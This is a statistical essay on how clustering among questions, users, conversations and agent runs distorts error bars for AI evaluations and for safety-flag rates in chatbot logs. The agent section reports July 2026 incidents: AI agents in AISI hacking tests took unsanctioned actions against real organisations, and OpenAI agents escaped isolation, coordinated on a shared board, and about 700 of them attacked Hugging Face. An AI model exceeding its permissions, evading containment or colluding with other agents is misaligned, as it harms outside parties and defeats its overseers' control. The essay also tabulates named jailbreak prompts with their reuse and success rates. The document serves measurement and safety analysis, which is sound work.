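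Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this problem is becoming more common as tests get smaller and more specialised. Labelling 510 documents for one test of contract understanding cost an estimated $2 million. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

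Rare failures make the problem worse. With 100 samples, the lower limit is negative when one to three fail, and if none fail, the interval has zero width, which would mean the model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance of passing 100 independent samples, so at least 13% of the intervals miss the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian one. With no failures in 100 samples, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%.

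The Wilson interval still assumes independent questions. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model with parameters a = dθ and b = d(1 − θ), so ρ = 1/(1 + d). Here θ is now the language model's overall success rate, and d controls how much the clusters differ. They draw many pairs of θ and d from a prior distribution, which represents what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. They weight each pair by the probability of the observed cluster totals under that pair, then resample the values of θ using those weights. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled values. HiBayES, another software package, fits more general hierarchical models.

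In simulations of small clustered tests, only the Bayesian method achieved the right coverage across sample sizes; clustered standard errors did not. The comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same distributions as the prior. The prior also assumes strong clustering. Under it, d has an exponential distribution with mean 1, which puts the median ρ at 0.59 and the probability that ρ is below 0.1 at about 1 in 8,000. A wider prior would be better for an analyst who expects weak clustering, because this one would probably make the interval too wide.

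### New wording from the same source

A test with 5,000 differently worded prompts may contain only 100 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many versions. Every test used 100 problems. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten versions of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so changing a problem's details often left its difficulty much the same.

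The correction is again weaker when there are few clusters. Qiu resampled whole templates, an alternative to clustered standard errors, but with ten templates this raised coverage only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, resampling whole projects gave 53% coverage with 40 tasks from two projects. With one project, coverage was zero because there was no other project to resample. Ordinary intervals did better, with 83% coverage for one project, because the correlation within projects was only about 0.04.

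Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on the concentrated maths tests and 94% to 95% on the programming tests. However, the earlier results must resemble those of the new test, and the estimate describes a typical system, so it may not fit every system.

Even if a correction works well, a shared source may not have caused the clustering. Qiu grouped another maths set, MATH-500, by subject and level and found a ρ of 0.40. Widening the intervals worked well when the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw. When every draw had the same mix, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage, so the changing mix caused the extra variance.

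### Failures that cluster within a task

Clustering also occurs among the separate requirements of one task. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHarness*, tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give outdated or contradictory information. A task has about 5.5 required checks on average, and the agent passes only if it passes them all. Lai and colleagues compared the pass rates with those expected if the checks failed independently:

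| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed | Expected if independent | Excess (points) | Overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 14.9 | 1.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 25.2% | 10.8% | 14.4 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2% | 24.5% | 10.2% | 14.3 | 2.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 15.3 | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 1.13 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 172 tasks, compared with about 83 expected if failures were independent. Clustering raised the pass rate because failed checks were concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with none. All 15 models showed this excess, with overdispersion figures from 1.13 to 2.23. If these figures are ratios of observed variance to binomial variance, 2.23 corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.28 between checks in the same task.

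Differences in difficulty could produce this pattern even if checks failed independently within each task. To control for difficulty, Lai and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups according to how well the other models did on them. They measured "co-failure lift", which is how many times more likely a second check is to fail, once one has failed, than if checks failed independently. Claude Opus 5 had a lift of 1.49 over all tasks, and 2.10, 1.37 and 1.04 on easy, medium and hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lift of 1.42 over all tasks, but its lifts within the three groups were close to 1, at 1.09, 1.00 and 1.03. On easy tasks, 11 of the 15 models still had a lift significantly above 1.

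Lai and colleagues attribute the remaining clustering to misunderstandings that ruin a whole task. This is plausible, but the three groups control only coarsely for difficulty, because tasks within a group still differ. Some clustering could also arise because an agent that runs out of steps fails every check it has not reached. Lai and colleagues also conclude that errors on hard tasks accumulate independently. This conclusion is weaker because lift cannot exceed one divided by the failure rate. If 80% of checks fail, the highest possible lift is 1.25, so a value near 1 on hard tasks partly reflects this limit.

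The tasks may also be clustered. They come from 20 scenarios with 30 tasks each, and pass rates ranged from 4.1% to 32.2% across groups of tasks that use different tools. Lai and colleagues say they computed standard errors by resampling by scenario, but the standard error of 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5 matches the formula for 600 independent tasks. A correlation of only 0.03 between tasks in the same scenario would raise it to about 2.4 points, so the published standard errors may be too small.

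### How variance divides between models and tests

A model can also do well on one safety test and badly on another. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variance in scores among models, tests and combinations of the two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses it to ask whether a ranking of agents would survive a change of tasks or supporting software. An agent may give the same result on every run and still lose its place in the ranking when that software changes. The generalizability coefficient is

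G = σ_o² / (σ_o² + σ_δ²)

where σ_o² is the variance between the models' average scores and σ_δ² is the variance that can change their relative positions. A G of 1 means that a new set of tests would rank the models in the same way.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the method to safety tests run with different scaffolds, the software through which a model works. About 58.8% of the random variance came from particular combinations of model and test. The estimated G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which was too wide to determine whether a combined safety score ranks models reliably. Even with eight scaffolds and 12 tests, the projected G was only 0.51. Adding prompts to one test does little to reduce the variance from combinations of model and test, because the model's advantage or weakness on that test remains.

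### What test prompts cannot show about use in the field

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats the test questions as a random draw from a larger population, and its error formulas give an interval for that population. Real users choose their prompts, so their mix of prompts may differ from it. Suppose one of 100 test prompts always fails and the other 99 each fail 1% of the time, for an overall failure rate of about 2%. If the bad prompt makes up 5% of real use, perhaps because it gets users something the model should refuse, the failure rate in the field is about 6%. If users abandon it and it falls to 0.1% of use, the rate is 1.1%. Sampling the same prompts more times would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to either field rate.

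*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines this mismatch as the largest gap, among the agents considered, between an agent's average performance on the test tasks and its average on the tasks in deployment. Even a simple difference in the mix of tasks can change the average score. When Qiu chose programming projects with equal probability, the average was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full set of 500 tasks, where some projects supply far more tasks than others.

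Users also react to the answers they get. In the beta-binomial example, a random prompt has a 2% chance of failing, but a prompt that has failed once has a chance of p + ρ(1 − p), or 26.5%, of failing the next time. Someone trying to defeat the model's safeguards will reuse that prompt, while someone who wanted a correct answer will probably rephrase the question or give up. If the conversation continues, the first bad answer stays in the model's input and may lead to another, an effect that cannot be measured with separate test samples. A test can estimate the 26.5%, but only records of real use can show how often people return to a prompt, or how strongly failures cluster by user and integration.

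## Chatbot users who account for many flagged conversations

Companies and researchers usually use automated classifiers to flag certain kinds of messages in logs of real conversations. Some flags mark a harmful answer by the model, which is an incident. Others mark something the user wrote, such as a sign of suicidal intent. These flags measure exposure, the number of chances the model has to respond badly. If a few users account for most of the exposure, they will probably account for most of the incidents too.

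### Rates per message, per conversation and per user

Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 users in one week. Ten heavy users send 1,000 messages each, and a classifier flags 1% of them. The other 990 users send ten messages each, and the classifier flags 0.1%. If user i has xᵢ flags in nᵢ messages and there are K users, an analyst could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
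| Rate per message | Σxᵢ / Σnᵢ | 0.55% |
| Average of the users' own rates | (1/K) Σ(xᵢ/nᵢ) | 0.11% |
| Share of users with at least one flag | (users with xᵢ > 0) / K | 2.0% |

The company can use the rate per message to estimate how much flagged traffic to expect. This rate mostly reflects the ten heavy users, who send half the messages and account for 91% of the flags. If five of them left, it would fall to 0.40% even though no user's risk had changed. The average of the users' individual rates is the risk that a message from a randomly chosen user is flagged. The share of users with at least one flag measures how common the problem is among users. It depends on the length of the period, because a user has more chances to be flagged in a year than in a week.

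A rate per conversation is different again, because analysts often count a conversation as flagged if any message in it is flagged. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to a million conversations with 25 language models and flagged 54,427 of them, or 5.4%. Longer conversations are more likely to be flagged under this rule. If each message independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, a two-message conversation has a 2% chance and a 100-message conversation has a 63% chance. The rule also counts a conversation only once, whether it contains one flagged message or fifty.

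The sampling method determines which of these rates a study can estimate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. The first has 1.58 million messages, and each user counts in proportion to the number of messages they sent. The second includes at most six messages per user. In the first sample, someone with 1,000 messages counts 100 times as much as someone with ten, but in the second they count equally if each contributes six.

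### Flagged messages per flagged ChatGPT user

OpenAI has published both a user rate and a message rate for the same kind of flag, so outsiders can estimate how strongly the flags cluster. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which came out on 27 October, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or 25.7 each. The average number of flagged messages per flagged user is therefore

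(0.0001 × 25.7) / 0.0007 = 3.7

This is about 1.8 million flagged messages a week from 490,000 users. If every message had the same independent 0.01% chance of being flagged, the flags would come from nearly 1.8 million different users, about 0.26% of all users, and almost all of them would have exactly one.

OpenAI gives similar pairs of figures for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for suicide. The last column below shows how far rounding alone could move each result:

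| Type of flag | Weekly users | Messages | Flags per flagged user | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 3.7 | 1.7 to 5.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.1 | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 8.6 | 7.5 to 9.8 |

The suicide figure is probably too high because the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For emotional reliance, the definitions match more closely and rounding matters less, so I would put more weight on the 5.1 than on the other two results.

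All three results also combine July's usage with flag rates published in October. If the average user sent 30 messages a week by October, the 3.7 would become 4.3. OpenAI does not say whether its message rate counts ChatGPT's replies. If it does, there could be about twice as many flagged messages per user.

Uneven use alone cannot explain the clustering. Suppose again that every message has a 0.01% chance of a flag. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a week would expect 0.1 flags a week, and would average only 1.05 in weeks with at least one. To average 3.7 in those weeks, they would have to send about 36,000 messages a week. The flagged users' messages must therefore be much more likely to be flagged than other people's, probably because someone in a crisis keeps writing about it.

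Classifier errors could bias the result in either direction. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect more real cases, and even a good classifier can produce many when the conditions are this rare. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, errors alone would produce a rate of 0.01%. But errors scattered at random would nearly all fall on different users. If the user rate counts everyone with a flagged message, scattered errors can make up at most about 27% of the flags, because any more would push the share of flagged users above 0.07%. Errors can also cluster. For example, a novelist who spends a week writing a character with delusions might set off the classifier dozens of times.

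Classifiers that examine one message at a time may miss some users entirely. OpenAI notes elsewhere that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. If the user rate is based on whole conversations but the message rate is not, dividing the message rate by the user rate understates the number of relevant messages per user.

Harmful answers may cluster more than the flags do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. The model might refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, for example, but respond worse after many messages. OpenAI later reported that its newer models were over 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations. Even with that improvement, the remaining failures would fall mainly on the people who talk to the model longest.

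### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published rates per conversation for a related set of problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that do not fit the user's values. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of the rest.

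Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations and severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

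Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. They did not track users from one conversation to another, so their rates do not show how many people were affected. The 76,000 conversations could come from as many people or from a much smaller group who have several such conversations a day.

The published error bars are Wilson intervals, which assume independent conversations. For rare flags, the design effect is roughly Σxᵢ²/Σxᵢ, where xᵢ is the number of flagged conversations from user i. The 0.048% rate corresponds to about 720 flagged conversations. If each came from a different user, the design effect would be 1 and the published interval would be right. If 180 users had four each, the design effect would be 4 and the interval would widen to between 0.041% and 0.055%.

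How much of this clustering reaches the sample depends on how much of Claude's traffic the sample contains. If the complete log has a design effect of D and the analyst takes a random fraction f of its conversations, the design effect in the sample is

1 + f(D − 1)

With D = 4, the design effect is 2.5 for a 50% sample but only 1.03 for a 1% sample, because a small sample rarely includes the same user twice. The published intervals could therefore be nearly right for the average conversation that week. A small random sample gives a precise rate per conversation but contains almost no information about repeat users.

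Counting each conversation once also hides clustering within conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe groups of conversations in which Claude kept confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In most groups with distorted beliefs, the problem got worse as the conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation. Here one failure does seem to make the next more likely, like contagion in the factory models.

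### Repeated prompts and heavy users in public logs

At least one of two large public collections of conversations cannot supply the missing counts per user. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million from 204,736 internet addresses. The LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations came from 210,479 addresses, but the fields that Zheng and colleagues list for each released record do not include a user identifier, so outsiders cannot group the flagged conversations by user.

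The best evidence of repetition is a count by Zhao and colleagues of seven widely shared "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. They counted an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the response:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
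| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |

The 3,903 uses of Narotica came from 211 addresses. If they had been spread at random across all the addresses, about 3,870 different addresses would have used it. The two prompts with the lowest success rates also have the fewest uses per user, which suggests that people drop prompts that fail and keep ones that work. However, seven prompts are too few to establish this, and among the other five, uses per user do not rise with the success rate.

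Later work on WildChat shows how far heavy users can shift an overall rate. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction in 573,453 English conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the conversations, but only 7.1% when they kept one conversation per user. Among the users who requested fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They estimate that 12,947 addresses belonged to 10,082 users. If those 10,082 are the users who requested fiction, the top 2% are about 200 people who averaged nearly 800 fiction conversations each in a little over a year.

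Much of the fiction is also toxic by the dataset's own labels, which count a conversation as toxic if either classifier flags any part of it. Of the 94,870 toxic English conversations, 67,744 (71%) were fiction. There seems to be no published count of toxic conversations from the most active users in either WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the top 2% of fiction users had the same share of toxic stories as other fiction users, they would account for about 54,000 (57%) of the toxic English conversations. The true share could be much higher or lower, because heavy users may want different kinds of stories.

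*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) comes closer to reporting a distribution per user, though its classifiers detect signs of emotional use, such as pet names, rather than harm. Among about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

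WildChat's heavy users are probably not typical of chatbot users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger edition of WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat had too many "power users" and many prompts that looked like the output of automated scripts. Copilot use was also uneven, with most people using it on only a few days and a small number using it on many.

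The Copilot records also give some support for lasting differences between users. People who later became heavy users already wrote different kinds of messages at the start. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes Hicke and Tomlinson found in individual users over six months. This evidence is indirect, because they measured habits such as message complexity rather than incidents. But if people keep their habits, a user who accounted for many flags last month is likely to do so again this month.

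### The design effect for clusters of unequal size

With such uneven use, the average number of messages per user is a poor guide to the loss of precision. Let user i have nᵢ messages, and let N = Σnᵢ be the total. User i contributes nᵢ variances and nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) covariances, so repeating the earlier calculation gives the design effect:

1 + ρ (Σnᵢ²/N − 1)

This is the formula for equal clusters with Σnᵢ²/N in place of the cluster size. If one message is picked at random, Σnᵢ²/N is the expected number of messages from the person who wrote it. It also equals the mean cluster size multiplied by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean.

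In the example with 1,000 users, the average is 19.9 messages, but half of the messages come from users who sent 1,000. A ρ of 0.01 then has the following effects:

| | Everyone sends 19.9 messages | Ten users send half the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Σnᵢ²/N | 19.9 | 507 |
| Design effect | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Effective sample size | about 16,700 | about 3,300 |

An estimated 200 people had nearly 800 fiction conversations each in WildChat, so Σnᵢ²/N is about 620 or more. If ρ were 0.1, the 195,271 conversations would give no more information about a rate than about 3,100 independent ones.

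Capping the number of messages per user prevents these large design effects. With a cap of six, as in one of the ChatGPT samples, the design effect could not exceed 2.5 even with ρ = 0.3. But capping gives light users more weight, so the result no longer estimates the rate per message. The analyst can correct this by giving heavy users more weight, but that brings back some of the uncertainty the cap removed.

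The formula assumes that every user has the same expected rate before the analyst sees the data, whether the user sends ten messages or a thousand. If heavy users also have a higher rate, as in the example, the total depends on how many of them are in the sample, which the formula does not account for.

### Resampling users instead of messages

The bootstrap avoids that assumption. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and checking how much the rate changes between them. To allow for clustering, the analyst draws whole users:

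1. Group the log by user, and record each user's number of messages nᵢ and flags xᵢ.
2. From the K users, draw K at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a user appears, include all of that user's messages and flags.
3. Divide the total flags in this new sample by its total messages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting rates and take the middle 95% as the interval.

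In the product described at the start, 500 users open 20 sessions each, and two of those users have all 20 incidents, ten each. If the analyst resamples individual sessions, the number of incidents usually falls between 12 and 29, which gives an interval of 1.2 to 2.9 per 1,000 sessions. This is close to the Poisson interval because the procedure treats sessions as independent. If the analyst resamples users, the two affected users appear a total of zero to five times in the middle 95% of samples. Each appearance adds ten incidents, so the interval is 0 to 5 per 1,000 sessions.

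About 13% of these resamples contain neither affected user and give a rate of zero, which is impossible for a product that has already had 20 incidents. The bootstrap can only reuse the people in the log, so it works badly when a few users account for nearly all the incidents. It fails completely when there are no incidents, since every resample then has a rate of zero. A Bayesian model is safer in those cases.

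Resampling users also preserves clustering at lower levels, such as several flags in one conversation, but not clustering across users. If one faulty integration affects hundreds of users, the analyst needs to resample integrations.

For an approximate answer without resampling, the analyst can calculate the overall rate r and then the standard error

√[Σ(xᵢ − r nᵢ)²] / N

This is the cluster-robust formula used for repeated prompts, with users as the clusters. It allows for differences in how much each person uses the chatbot, but like the bootstrap, it requires a log that identifies which messages came from the same person.

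### Why accounts and privacy rules hide clusters

An account does not always correspond to one person. Chatterji and colleagues warn that their user counts probably exceed the number of people, because some people have several accounts, and those who use ChatGPT without logging in may be counted twice if they clear their cookies or switch devices. Replacement accounts matter most for safety, because the people who open them include users whom the company has suspended. If one person draws twelve flags under three successive accounts, four under each, that person appears in the log as three moderately risky users instead of one very risky user, and their contribution to Σxᵢ² falls from 144 to 48.

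Shared accounts, by contrast, make the clustering seem stronger than it is. Five relatives with one flag each look like one person with five, so the company may expect the "user" to repeat the behaviour even though none of the relatives has repeated it.

Counting users by internet address can split one person into several or merge several people into one. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, while many people can share one address on an office or university network. To remove shared networks from the larger edition of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed about 0.17% of addresses (3,099) but about 21% of conversations (677,000). The rule suits a study of ordinary users, but it would also remove any individual with hundreds of flagged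 conversations. The remaining addresses averaged only 1.4 conversations each, so many people are probably split across several addresses.

Gupta and colleagues tried to account for users who appeared under several addresses by merging addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts. They note that the method can merge different people who used the same template. This would be a serious problem in a study of jailbreaks, because strangers often copy the same prompt from the internet.

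Privacy rules limit the analysis even when a company can identify its users. Sharma and colleagues could study only single transcripts because of these rules, and ordinary Claude.ai records are kept only for a limited time, which rules out long histories. The ChatGPT samples exclude banned accounts, deleted conversations, and people who opted out of sharing their messages for training. These exclusions protect users, but they may remove some of the largest clusters.

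Companies could publish the necessary information without identifying anyone. The total flags Σxᵢ and the sum of squares Σxᵢ² are enough to calculate an approximate design effect. A table showing how many users had one flag, two flags and so on would be better. Chatterji and colleagues did not report any employment category with fewer than 100 users. A table of flags per user could easily meet the same rule, because about 490,000 users are flagged each week.

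### Zero-inflated models

More than 99.9% of ChatGPT's weekly users have no flag for psychosis or mania. Analysts sometimes respond to so many zeros with a zero-inflated model, in which a share 1 − π of users can never have an incident and the rest follow an ordinary count model. With a Poisson model for the users at risk, the probability of no incidents is

P(0) = 1 − π + π e^(−λ)

A zero-inflated model suits cases where some users have no exposure. An account without image generation, for example, cannot produce a harmful image. The model is less convincing for mental health, because anyone might go through a crisis. A negative binomial model with a very small k also predicts almost all zeros, but it gives every user some risk.

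OpenAI's two figures for psychosis and mania cannot show which model is better, because both models can match them exactly. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the zero-inflated Poisson model needs π = 0.072% and λ = 3.6, and the negative binomial needs k = 0.0003. The models then give different answers to other questions:

| | Zero-inflated Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users with exactly one flag | 10% | 40% |
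| Flagged users with ten or more | 0.4% | 8% |
| Design effect for a complete log | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Next week's flags from users with none this week | 3% | 11% |

The last row assumes that each user's risk stays the same from week to week. New crises begin all the time, so both percentages are probably too low. The first two rows don't depend on this assumption, and OpenAI could check them by counting how many flagged users had one flag and how many had ten or more. A company that knows which accounts lack a feature can leave them out of the exposure instead of using a zero-inflated model to account for them.

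## Agent incidents of July 2026: counting actions, runs or events

An AI agent may work on one task for hours or days, so a single run can contain many harmful actions. Agents that run at the same time can also influence each other. Both happened in two cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and each incident count depends on whether the analyst counts actions, runs or whole events.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

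### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and took the other two actions, both in the same run. The remaining nine affected runs must therefore belong to Mythos 5, and the other five models had no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. The intervals below are Wilson intervals:

| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share affected (95% interval) | Actions | Actions per run |
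|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% (11.4% to 35.2%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% (0.5% to 14.5%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5% to 14.4%) | 19 | 0.16 |

The runs averaged 0.156 actions each (Poisson interval 0.094 to 0.243), and 8.2% of runs were affected. The first figure is nearly twice the second because affected runs averaged 1.9 actions each. The 8.2% is more useful for estimating how often a run will need investigating, and the 0.156 for estimating how many actions investigators will have to trace. Both figures depend on how many runs each model received. With Mythos 5 alone, 21% of runs would have been affected.

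The choice of unit also changes how strong the evidence for a difference between the two models looks. If the models were equally risky and the actions were independent, the chance of a gap at least as large as 17 actions in 43 runs against 2 in 35 would be about 0.2%. Counting affected runs instead, 9 of 43 against 1 of 35, raises that chance to about 2%, although one model's rate is about seven times the other's either way.

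A single "action" can itself group many items. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an account of AISI's longer technical report, describes one Mythos 5 run that created 145 code repositories, 33 software releases, four organisations and four public notes on GitHub. Counting each of these 186 items separately would make the total roughly ten times as large. AISI's post uses both "actions" and "cases" for the unit, and the passage from the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes uses "instances".

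### Limits on the variance-to-mean ratio

The totals do not show how the 17 Mythos 5 actions were divided among the nine affected runs, but they limit the possibilities. Let xᵢ be the number of actions in run i. The mean is 19/122, or 0.156, and the variance is

(Σxᵢ² − 19²/122) / 121

so only Σxᵢ² is unknown. The GPT-5.6 Sol run contributes 2² = 4. The Mythos 5 runs contribute the least if the actions were spread as evenly as possible, with two in each of eight runs and one in the ninth, which gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33. They contribute the most if eight runs had one action each and the ninth had nine, which gives 8 + 81 = 89. The total is therefore between 37 and 93, and the variance-to-mean ratio is between 1.8 and 4.8.

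A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) narrows this down. The commenter summarises the technical report and lists seven events in the most serious Mythos 5 run. If each of the 19 actions belongs to exactly one run, that leaves ten for the other eight runs, and the ratio must be 3.4 or 3.5. Since the number is second-hand, the wider range is safer to quote. The table shows what each division would do to the interval for the number of actions per run, using the normal approximation:

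| Actions in the nine Mythos 5 runs | Variance-to-mean ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight runs with 2, one with 1 | 1.8 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| One with 7, two with 2, six with 1 | 3.4 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| One with 9, eight with 1 | 4.8 | 0.003 to 0.31 |

If one run had nine actions, the data would barely rule out a rate near zero, even though ten separate runs were affected. This is partly because the normal approximation works poorly in small samples with rare failures.

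Differences between the models explain little of this overdispersion. If every run's count were Poisson and only the models' average rates differed, the expected variance-to-mean ratio would be about 1.2. Within the 43 Mythos 5 runs alone, the ratio is between 1.6 and 5.0. AISI found the 17 actions in nine of these runs, whereas 17 actions scattered at random would affect about 14.

Runs also differ in length, so they are not equal units of exposure. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that AISI reviewed 212,840 messages, an average of about 1,740 per run, and that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Dividing by hours or messages would not cleanly correct for this, because going out of bounds may itself make a run longer. AISI also terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, and some of them might otherwise have produced further actions.

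### Runs that affected each other

Correcting for several actions in one run still treats the 122 runs as independent, which they were not. AISI states that the 19 cases were "not separate incidents" but clustered into a few connected behaviours, mainly a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. Each of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs had at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine of the 19. If most of the actions did come from one line of activity, it must have extended over more than one run.

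AISI found that later agents discovered and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. One affected run therefore made others more likely, which is contagion in the sense of the factory models. The two models' results are not independent either. According to Chaos Labs, the GPT-5.6 Sol run used something that a Mythos 5 run had left behind, so GPT-5.6 Sol's count might have been zero if AISI had tested it alone.

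Some runs were also connected by a shared fault in the prompt, which wrongly ruled out the intended way into the network. Gooding reports that both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs had this error. It can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw them in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Still, the models can be compared fairly only if the faulty prompts were spread evenly over their runs.

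How much do these connections matter? AISI does not say how many connected behaviours "a few" is. The table below uses three as an example and gives exact Poisson intervals for the expected number in another test of the same size:

| What counts as one independent event | Count | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 19 | 11.4 to 29.7 | 2.6 |
| Each affected run | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
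| Each group of connected runs, if there were three | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| The whole episode | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

An investigator can often tell which row applies. If the record of each affected run shows whether the agent had found material from an earlier run, the investigator can separate the runs that started an episode from those that followed. The rate of new episodes depends on the first group, and the second group shows how far an episode spreads.

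AISI examined these runs closely because one of them set off a security alert, which is another reason not to treat 8.2% as a typical rate for its tests. If there had been ten other similar evaluations with 122 runs each and no unsanctioned actions, the overall rate would be 10 in 1,342, or 0.7%. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for comparable behaviour, and the runs it checks should count in the denominator even if it finds nothing.

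### One attack or 700 attackers

The problem is larger in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

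The same episode supplies a wide choice of units:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Message-board entries | about 1.2 million |
| Separate messages and files | more than 70,000 |
| Agents on the message board | about 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 |

The first two counts describe the same material. Agents split each of about 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of entries, so counting entries overstates the number of communications by a factor of about 17.

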